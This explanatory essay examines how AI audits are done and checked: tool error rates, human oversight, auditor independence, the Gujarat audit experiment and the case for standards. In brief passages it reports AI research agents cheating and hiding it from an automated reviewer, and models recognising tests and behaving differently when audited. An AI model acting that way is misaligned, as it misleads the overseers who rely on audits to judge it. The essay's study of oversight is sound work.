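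*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even when they could correct the same errors from an outside source. An auditor should at least avoid asking a model to check its own work in the conversation that produced it.

Favouritism is a separate problem that seems to be shrinking. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes research showing that LLM graders prefer text they wrote themselves. But Claude Mythos Preview raised its scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written the text, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of the model.

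The tool may also come from the company being audited. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a June 2026 report on one of its models includes a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". This is reasonable in a company's own testing, but an outside auditor who relied on the same tools would be less independent than the audit report might suggest. Petri's code is public, so outsiders can at least inspect and change it.

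Some tools produce false evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a technique meant to make models more honest, but it often made them confess to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The audited system may also deceive the tool. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs by AI research agents, and some of the agents hid it from an automated reviewer.

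### Checking the tools

The simplest safeguard is to check a random sample by hand, including records that the tool cleared. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 of the medical chatbot's conversations and clears 9,500. The auditor reads a random 300 of those and finds nothing dangerous. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the cleared conversations, or about 95, could still be dangerous. An auditor who read only the 500 flagged conversations would find the tool's false alarms but not the dangerous conversations it had missed.

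Another safeguard is for the auditor to plant a known number of errors in the records. If the auditor plants 50 dangerous answers and the tool finds 40, its detection rate is 80%. If it also finds 12 real dangerous answers, the best estimate of the real total is 12 divided by 0.8, or 15, so it has probably missed about three. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Obvious errors would make the tool look much better than it is.

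Auditors can also use tools from different makers. If two tools each miss 10% of violations and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of violations will get past both. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models used as checkers. With that correlation, 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09, or just over 3%, would get past both. That is still fewer than one tool would miss alone, but more than three times as many as if the errors were unrelated.

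*Automating ML for Science* (2026) used all three kinds of check on AI agents doing research, with known cases of cheating instead of planted ones. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each caught all five known cases, agreed that another 40 runs were clean, and matched human judgement in the 15 further reports that people checked. These results are encouraging, but the cheating was fairly obvious, and catching five out of five is consistent with missing up to 45% of such cases.

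### Can people stay in charge?

The results above count against the usual argument for keeping humans in charge, which is that they will catch the machine's mistakes. People can't read enough, and those in Shenoy and colleagues' study did poorly even when they had 90 minutes and AI help for a single project.

People may also stop checking an AI's results carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the more an organisation must pay people to stay alert. A reviewer who has seen 2,000 correct results in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid.

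The evidence on this tendency, called automation bias, is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The effect was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their real jobs, so professional auditors may do better than the volunteers in many experiments.

It makes sense for people to choose the criteria, judge a sample before seeing the tool's scores, investigate the serious cases and decide what those cases mean. Requiring a person to approve every result would probably make an audit slower without making it much better. Like their tools, human auditors should have to show that they can find planted errors.

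### Auditors and overseers

The human auditor and the human overseer of a running system have different jobs, though they are easy to confuse. In the hiring example, the overseer is the recruiter who can overrule a score before the retailer rejects someone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says overseers are usually experts in the subject or people trained to notice AI failures. The auditor comes from outside, often months later, and doesn't decide who gets an interview.

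The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an auditor may have to check whether the recruiter's oversight works. A policy stating that a person reviews every score is weak evidence that it does, because reviewers may leave the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it.

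The auditor could check how often recruiters overrule the software and how long they spend on each application. Better still, the auditor could put 20 obviously wrong scores into a practice queue. If the recruiters correct only four, their review isn't providing much oversight.

### What a signature adds

The person who signs an audit has to answer for it. A regulator can ask that person why they treated a missing test as minor, a professional body can discipline them, and someone who relied on the report may be able to sue them. A model can't lose a licence or pay damages. If asked later why it cleared a conversation, it may give a plausible but false explanation.

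Illinois will require the lead auditor to sign, and California will be able to remove auditors from its register. Financial auditing already has a suitable arrangement for delegated work. Wang explains that the partner in charge must direct, supervise and review what the team does. A firm could apply the same arrangement to AI tools, so that the partner has to check their output as they would a junior employee's work.

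The signature means little if the partner hasn't done this. The audit report should therefore include the tools and their versions, the error rates the auditor measured, and how much a person read. Readers should be able to find out, for example, if the software read 10,000 conversations and the person who signed read 20.

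## Who is qualified to audit AI, and who checks the auditors?

In most countries, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor and sign a report. These auditors come from accounting firms, certification bodies, small specialist firms, non-profits and universities. They have different skills and different reasons to go easy on a client, and many have nobody checking their work.

### Who does the work now

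Accounting firms know how to plan an audit, gather evidence and document it, and an accountant who signs a false report can lose their licence. Journal of Accountancy, which the accountants' own institute publishes, adds that licensed accountants must have subject experts on their teams. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) says the largest accounting firms could handle the procedural parts of the EU's platform audits, but that the field struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved. Brown, whose firm BABL AI sells audits and training, mainly blames a lack of criteria, which hiring more engineers wouldn't have fixed.

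Certification bodies have long experience auditing the same companies year after year, and accreditation bodies can check them against ISO/IEC 42006. But certification bodies mostly examine management systems, and an auditor who is good at spotting missing records may not know how to test a model.

Specialist bias auditors know the statistics and the employment rules, but a small firm may depend on a few clients and get too close to them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, whose auditors let the company help frame the audit questions.

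Non-profit evaluators probably know the most about frontier models. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, for example, and SecureBio on biological risks. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that such groups test models but don't attest to compliance with a law, and that many have research relationships with the developers. They say Illinois forbids such relationships. That goes too far, because the law forbids financial interests, and a research partnership need not involve one. (They also founded a company that sells AI assurance.)

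Academics often have the technical skills to audit AI and no product to sell. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to do audit work alongside their studies. However, a student who audits a developer may apply for a job there a few months later, which creates a conflict of interest.

These groups could work together. Miles Brundage, that proposal's lead author, talks of "dream teams" that might include people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm, a safety non-profit and a university, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. But someone still has to lead the team and sign the audit. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) points out that financial auditors already struggle to supervise other firms' work on parts of a large company,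 even when the work is familiar. An accountant who doesn't understand a test of whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons can hardly tell whether a subcontractor did it well.

### What the credentials test

In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. It covers AI governance, risk, operations and tools. Candidates must pass an exam, and holders renew every three years through continuing education rather than another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*. It is unclear how many people hold it.

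Candidates for ISACA's AI audit certificate must already have an audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for IT auditors, or an American accountant's licence if they work in IT audit or advice. A researcher who has spent five years finding hidden behaviour in language models would therefore first have to qualify as an auditor, while an accountant who has never tested a model may be able to get the certificate. The exam is a reasonable check of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the holder can find a fault in a real system. Asking candidates to find planted errors would test that much better.

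The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is trying to build a profession open to more than accountants and IT auditors. *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that it planned a code of conduct, training curricula and eventually a certification programme. In May 2026, Brown said the code and a system for recognising training were still in development. The association calls itself the only global body for the profession, but customers can't yet learn much about an auditor's ability from membership. Britain's planned professional certificate is also some way off.

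### Are there enough auditors for 2028?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at non-profits and government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but a developer can't simply hire a government institute to do its Illinois audit.

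Demand is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many companies the laws cover and how thorough the audits are. Suppose ten developers need an Illinois audit, and each audit takes eight people three months. Spread evenly over a year, the audits would occupy 20 people full-time, which seems manageable, but they would need 80 people at once if they all took place in the same three months. Some of the few hundred would have conflicts of interest, and others would be busy with evaluations for the White House accord or the EU's code of practice. The draft federal law would double the number of audits by requiring them every six months.

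Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, but not immediately at the highest. They want someone to publish figures on audit capacity at least every quarter, so that legislators don't order more audits than auditors can do properly. Pay also limits capacity. Kahn notes that the few people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing.

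### Five threats to independence

The most familiar threat is that the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids making the fee depend on the result, but the auditor will still want next year's contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite research on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

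The second threat is selling advice as well as audits, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Even if different staff do the two jobs, a firm with a $1 million audit and a $20 million consulting contract has a strong reason not to upset the client.

Even evaluators that charge nothing depend on developers' goodwill. Developers mostly decide who gets access to their models, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may not get access to the next one. METR acknowledged a related concern after its work at OpenAI.

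Staff also move between developers and auditors. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may own shares in their old company that they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction if a long waiting period would exclude too many experts.

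The last threat is payment in kind, such as the free model credits that METR used at OpenAI. Credits are a form of access if the auditor can spend them only on testing the developer's model, but they are closer to income if it can spend them on its other projects.

The organisations that propose rules for auditors have ties too. Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing but doesn't do audits. According to Kahn, its funders include the insurer behind AIUC-1 and current and former employees of frontier developers, though not executives.

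### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these problems comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Many audits cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggests that some auditors made the readings up.

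Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half of the plants for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
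- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Under the new system, that share was 80% lower, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had merely attracted more honest firms.

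Average pollution at the plants also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also made the estimated reduction larger. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

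*Outsider Oversight* cites the experiment as showing that auditors are more accurate when a common pool pays them. But Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together, so they couldn't separate their effects. Central payment alone might achieve little if plants could still choose lenient auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence that it helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

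### Would the same system work for AI?

Having the government choose auditors and check their work would probably work best for hiring tools. New York City has many employers, and its bias audits use a fixed formula. The city could assign the auditors, pay them from a fee on employers, and have someone recalculate a random fifth of the ratios from the original records.

Frontier developers are a harder case, partly because there are few of them and few people who can audit them. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only four firms can audit a particular developer, and one advises it, another has invested in it and a third is busy, a random draw can only pick the fourth.

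Back-checks are also harder for AI audits, because two competent auditors may get quite different results by using different prompts, whereas two engineers who sample the same waste water should get similar readings. A bonus for matching the second auditor might just teach the first to copy the second's methods. A safer check would have another team repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, using the first team's instructions, and reread some of the records. This would catch invented or careless results, but not a badly chosen test.

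An auditor of a frontier developer also needs time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. They add that auditors may care more about their reputations in a market with few firms, but that American experience shows concern for reputation isn't enough without regulation.

The case for central payment may be stronger for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, because an audit firm with five clients could lose a fifth of its income by angering one of them. Honest reports made the dirtiest plants in Gujarat more careful, but they won't necessarily do the same for AI developers unless the penalties are large enough to matter to them, and Illinois's fines may be too small.

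### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers can see an auditor's ties to the client | The ties remain, and there may be no other audit to read |
| Rotation | An auditor can't count on keeping a client for ever | The new auditor has to learn the company from scratch |
| Pooled funding | The client can't threaten to withhold payment | The client may still choose the auditor or restrict access |
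| Assignment by lottery or by a public body | The client can't shop for a lenient auditor | There may be few suitable auditors to assign |
| Public oversight | Someone can find and punish bad audits | The overseer needs experts, legal powers and its own independence |

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy and a sensible minimum. AEF-1, a standard that evaluation organisations published in 2025, already requires evaluators to do this.

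Rotating audit firms has a weaker record than one might expect. Under Gujarat's old system, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, yet false reports were still common. After Enron, three former heads of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

Pooled funding could come from insurers, business customers or a levy on developers. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of ten developers with $5 billion each would raise $50 million a year. That might pay for up to 50 audits at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, so cost isn't the main obstacle. They don't recommend a payment model because there is little evidence on which works best, but they would not let the developer pay for audits at the top two levels.

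*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers having a public body appoint private auditors. It predicts fewer conflicts of interest, though an appointed auditor could still be selling the developer other services. It also predicts more delay and warns that private auditors may have less access to evidence than officials. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests letting several auditors, none of them chosen by the developer, access a model before its release. That would make it harder for one friendly auditor to shape the public's view.

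Oversight of auditors is patchy. Professional bodies and state boards can discipline accountants, and accreditation bodies check certifiers, but nobody has a similar duty to check non-profit evaluators or academics. California's register will bring some AI auditors under state supervision from 2029.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer modelled on the American board that inspects financial auditors. It would accredit auditors, punish serious violations and write standards for the government to approve. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. It could also pay more than the government does, which would help it recruit people who understand frontier models. To limit industry influence, Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing.

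### Should auditors need a licence?

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, argues that auditors have to demonstrate their independence, not just declare it. They should disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria and have independent reviewers check their work. Accreditation gives customers another way to verify competence and impartiality. Accreditation matters most when an auditor finds a serious weakness and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the audit's scope, because an accredited firm that gives in has more to lose than a consultant who can start again under another name.

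Brown similarly argues that accountants settled most questions about independence and reporting long ago, and that AI auditors should spend their time on criteria and technical methods instead. Brown is mostly right, but existing professional rules haven't stopped some accountants from issuing near-identical SOC 2 reports. Desai also accepts that neither technical nor assurance experience qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

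The opposing worry is that a licence would shut out researchers who can't afford it or lack the usual qualifications. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a field already concentrated in well-resourced places, with few evaluators from poorer countries. Researchers who probe a company's model also risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. The paper doesn't attribute these problems to licensing, but an expensive licence would probably make them worse. Journalists investigated COMPAS and ordinary users noticed Twitter's biased photo-cropping without needing anyone's approval.

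Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which accredited auditors lead the work and people without accreditation can do parts of it, such as technical analysis. They also want "safe harbours", which would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Developers could promise this without waiting for a law.

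It seems sensible to require a licence for signing a compulsory audit, but not for testing a product and publishing the results. The signer of an Illinois audit decides whether a developer can tell the public that it substantially complied with the law, so someone should be able to disqualify a signer who does the job badly. A graduate student who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice makes no such decision, and others can check the finding by asking the chatbot the same questions.

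## Why are AI audits still done case by case?

Most AI auditors decide separately for each client what to examine, how to test it and what counts as a failure. The main problem with this is that readers can't compare one report with another. A licence would settle who may sign an AI audit, but the signer would still have to make these decisions.

Suppose a retailer is choosing between two hiring programs, each with a clean audit report. The first vendor's auditor had a year of real applications and checked whether women's pass rate was at least 80% of men's. The second vendor's auditor could only submit 500 invented CVs and looked for a statistically significant gap. The retailer can't tell which program is fairer because the auditors had different evidence and used different tests.

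Brown explains that accountants distinguish "established" criteria, which recognised bodies issue, from criteria developed for a particular engagement. Accounting rules are established, but auditors still have to develop most criteria for AI themselves and then judge whether those criteria are suitable. Even in the EU's audits of large platforms, which all fall under one law, Brown says each firm had to work out for itself what would satisfy the law's technical requirements.

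### What causes it?

One explanation is that AI has many uses. A hiring tool can reject people unfairly and a medical chatbot can recommend a fatal dose, so no single test suits both. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts agree on little about the main risks. The variety of uses explains why AI has no universal test, but not why two auditors of hiring software use different tests. Financial auditors examine banks and bakeries under the same general rules, and China has set pass marks for all public chatbots. Variety is a much bigger obstacle to common tests for general-purpose models, because nobody can list their uses in advance.

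AI systems also change after the audit. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that in less than a year ChatGPT got a new underlying model and then became able to process and generate images. In early 2023 programmers built AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers hadn't tested for this because they had assumed a model that only produced text couldn't do it.

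Changes in AI systems explain the lack of standard tests better than the lack of a shared audit method. Questions written for a chatbot reveal little about an agent that can spend money, but two auditors could still use the same method on the same day. Change mainly limits how long a report stays true. Brundage and colleagues say that parts of an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to list the assumptions behind it.

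Another cause is that many tests don't measure what they are supposed to. Standard tests are also a problem because developers can train on them. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. Even a developer that never trains on a test could use it to choose the best-scoring of ten versions of a model, which would inflate the score.

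Suppose auditors everywhere use the same 1,000 medical questions. One model can answer 50% of such questions when it hasn't seen them before, but its developer trained it on 400 of the 1,000. It gets all 400 right and half of the other 600, for a score of 70%. A competitor that can answer 60% of unseen questions, and was trained on none of these, scores 60% and looks worse.

A standards body could keep the questions secret and replace them often, as examiners do, but that wouldn't help if a model recognised the test in some other way. Krywko reports that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised who was asking, but newer ones don't. A standard test would probably be easier for a model to recognise than one an auditor had just invented, so auditors will always need some tests of their own. This matters much less for a conventional hiring program, which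 gives the same score whether or not it is being audited.

Access also differs from audit to audit. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually share confidential information with outsiders under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, sets minimum terms. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back. Some evaluators are less exposed to this pressure. In the discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research writes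 that losing Redwood's official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" but wouldn't threaten its existence.

Better access alone wouldn't make audits comparable. Auditors of the EU's large platforms have a legal right to the access they need, but they still used different methods.

Legislators have added to the problem by requiring audits before standards existed to cite. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", though hardly any exist for frontier AI. NTIA's *independent evaluations* explains that without agreed standards an audit may become a judgement that weighs many factors, which makes it more important for auditors to disclose their scope and methods. One commenter to NTIA wanted audits to stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. Auditors were already working case by case before legislators acted,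 but a vague law allows the practice to continue.

Finally, developers may prefer flexible terms. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, recommends "fit-for-purpose" assessments "where appropriate". Some flexibility is reasonable because testing for cyberattacks and testing for biological weapons require different experts, but a developer that decides what is appropriate can leave out, say, a troublesome model that only its own staff use. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by companies or by assessors they selected. This is slightly exaggerated, because government institutes also test some models.

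The motive is plausible but hard to prove, and some developers have asked for firmer rules. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments develop and publish standards for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Large developers might even benefit from detailed standards. The same article mentions CDT's warning about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because smaller competitors struggle to meet them.

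| Cause | What could reduce it | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Uses differ | Criteria for common uses, such as hiring and lending | General-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance |
| Systems change | Expiry rules and automatic monitoring | Tests that go out of date when models gain new abilities |
| Tests measure the wrong thing | Better tests and secret questions | Models that recognise tests |
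| Access depends on contracts | A legal right of access | Disputes about genuine secrets |
| Laws came before standards | Published standards that laws can cite | A delay whenever the technology changes |
| Developers prefer flexible terms | Fixed terms, and auditors that developers don't choose | The developers' motive |

Most of the remaining problems concern frontier models, where case-by-case auditing is partly unavoidable because a test that worked on last year's model may miss what this year's model can do. For hiring software, case-by-case auditing is largely an avoidable failing, since auditors could agree on much more than they have.

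### Should compulsory audits wait for standards?

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two allied trade groups argue that auditors need more than independence. In the letter that the California committee quotes, they say auditors should be "standards-based and standards-bound professionals" with certificates, a duty of confidentiality and consequences for misconduct. They also want clear standards that companies, the public and courts can use to judge an audit report. Without these, a company might have to show its secrets to somebody unqualified and then defend itself in court against that person's opinion.

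Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, warned that New York City's lax audit rules could lead to "fairwashing", according to NYU Tandon's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools*. She meant that an audit could approve a hiring program that is little better than a random choice.

But the trade groups wrote their letter to oppose AB 1405, the bill that eventually gave California some of what they said was missing: a register of auditors, rules on their independence and a way to remove bad ones. TechNet also opposed SB 813, which proposed a commission to write standards, saying it would add to a patchwork that already included proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The Chamber wanted changes to the bill, arguing that established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts over many years. Each objection has some merit, but accepting them all would postpone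 compulsory audits for a very long time, and the groups represent many of the companies that would be audited.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to begin at the lower assurance levels while standards improve with experience. They would standardise the process and the structure of the report, but let auditors choose their methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected. Anthropic made a similar case for trial and error in 2024. Stoyanovich criticised New York City's law but thought it much better than no law. "And until you try to regulate, you won't learn how," she said in NYU Tandon's *New York City moves to regulate how AI is used in hiring*.

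*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the underlying dilemma that governments may entrench bad policies by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting. The report favours early laws that make companies disclose evidence, which legislators can then use to write better laws.

Starting early gives auditors experience, but that experience doesn't turn into standards by itself. New York City's bias audits, for example, still have no pass mark. Brundage and colleagues propose funding public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors, which would partly address this. Analysts would need to see the audits' methods as well as their verdicts, so developers would have to accept less secrecy than most contracts now allow.

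Manheim and colleagues think today's standards can do harm, because inconsistent rules that quickly go out of date divide people's efforts. They propose a permanent audit standards board that would keep revising the rules. The board would also have auditors examine how developers build their models, since someone could tamper with training data without leaving a visible sign in the finished model. It would look at attitudes to safety too, as the US aviation regulator does when it assesses how employees see their company's safety culture. Another precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration, which inspects drug makers regularly and publishes the results.

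California considered something similar before it dropped the commission from SB 813. One supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect.

A permanent board could still be slow, and industry could gain too much influence over it, which Manheim and colleagues acknowledge has happened in drug regulation. Frequent revisions would also make it hard to compare a 2027 report with one from 2028. Auditors could reduce that problem by running some of the old tests alongside the new ones for a year. The board would need real audits to learn from, so this proposal works better alongside early audits than as a reason to delay them.

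Brown would rather build on the accountants' general standard, ISAE 3000, which the European Commission used as a benchmark for its platform audits. Brown thinks AI auditing still lacks suitable criteria, guidance on systems whose answers vary, and people with both audit and technical skills. The standard requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The system is fair" fails because nobody can check it. "Women's pass rate is at least 80% of men's" is specific enough to check, though an auditor would still have to ask whether it is complete.

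This describes the remaining work well, and Brown notes that auditors of environmental claims and cybersecurity had to do similar work first. But most of what a reader wants to know is still missing. ISAE 3000 allows auditors to develop criteria for a single engagement, so two auditors can follow it properly and still produce reports that nobody can compare.

CDT's support depends on how governments design the system. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It says New York City's law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT has also noted that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. Miranda Bogen, who directs its AI Governance Lab, says outside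 testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

CDT is right that an audit achieves little if nobody has to act on it. But broader audits are harder to standardise. New York City's bias audits are narrow, which makes their ratios easier to compare than the findings of most AI audits. A government that tried to cover every harm at once might get long reports full of judgements that vary from auditor to auditor.

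These positions can be combined. A government could adopt the accountants' rules for running an audit, have a board maintain the criteria for AI, and start with uses such as hiring, where auditors already have workable measures. The hardest disagreement is about frontier developers, for which criteria are weakest and the possible harm is greatest. Waiting for complete standards there seems a worse mistake than auditing without them, as long as auditors state in each report which tests and pass marks they chose.

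### Which parts could be standard now?

Suppose a hospital screens nurses with the same hiring software the retailer uses. Over six months, 100 men and 400 women apply, and the software selects 50 men and 160 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, which gives a ratio of 0.80 and a z-score of about 1.81. The retailer's warehouse had a ratio of 0.75 and a z-score of about 1.93.

Readers can compare these figures because both auditors used the same formulas on real applications, which didn't require them to agree on a pass mark. Auditors could therefore standardise the measures before governments decide what result is acceptable. This is useful because the four-fifths rule is in legal dispute in America and other countries may prefer another limit.

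Suppose the hospital's auditor talks to a senior nurse, who says that good candidates from abroad never seem to get interviews. The auditor checks and finds that the software selected 6 of the 60 applicants who had trained abroad, or 10%, compared with 204 of the other 440, or 46%. The software didn't recognise the names of foreign nursing qualifications. The standard comparison of men and women could not have revealed this, and comparing applicants by where they trained would be of little use for warehouse jobs that require no qualifications.

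| Part of the audit | Standard for both employers | Tailored to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The same bans and disclosures | How to use a nursing expert who once worked there |
| Scope | A list of versions, dates, jobs and exclusions | Which nursing jobs to include |
| Access | Application records, version history, logs and key staff | Records of foreign qualifications |
| Tests | Selection rates, ratio, z-score and amount of missing data | Results for nurses who trained abroad |
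| Criteria | Any limits set by law | Whether the scores reflect what nurses need to do |
| Report | The same headings, and a statement of what the auditor couldn't see | The likely cause and how to fix it |
| Expiry | The report lapses if the vendor replaces the model | Whether a new list of qualifications requires a full retest |

Some of the materials for the standard parts already exist. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* includes interview questions for each group involved, a table of who is responsible at each stage, a scale for judging the process and its results, and a report template. An auditor could use all of these at both the hospital and the warehouse, adding questions about nursing for the hospital.

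A tailored test can become standard later. If auditors at ten hospitals found the same fault in how nurse-screening software handles foreign qualifications, a standards body could add their test for it to every audit of such software. The auditors would have to publish the test, or at least send it to the standards body, so confidentiality terms should allow them to share methods even when the results stay secret.

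For a frontier developer, the tailored part would be much larger. Auditors could already use standard rules on independence, a standard list of the access they received and a standard report. They could also run a common set of secret questions on every developer's models. But they would need plenty of time for their own tests, especially when a new model can do something the question writers hadn't thought of.
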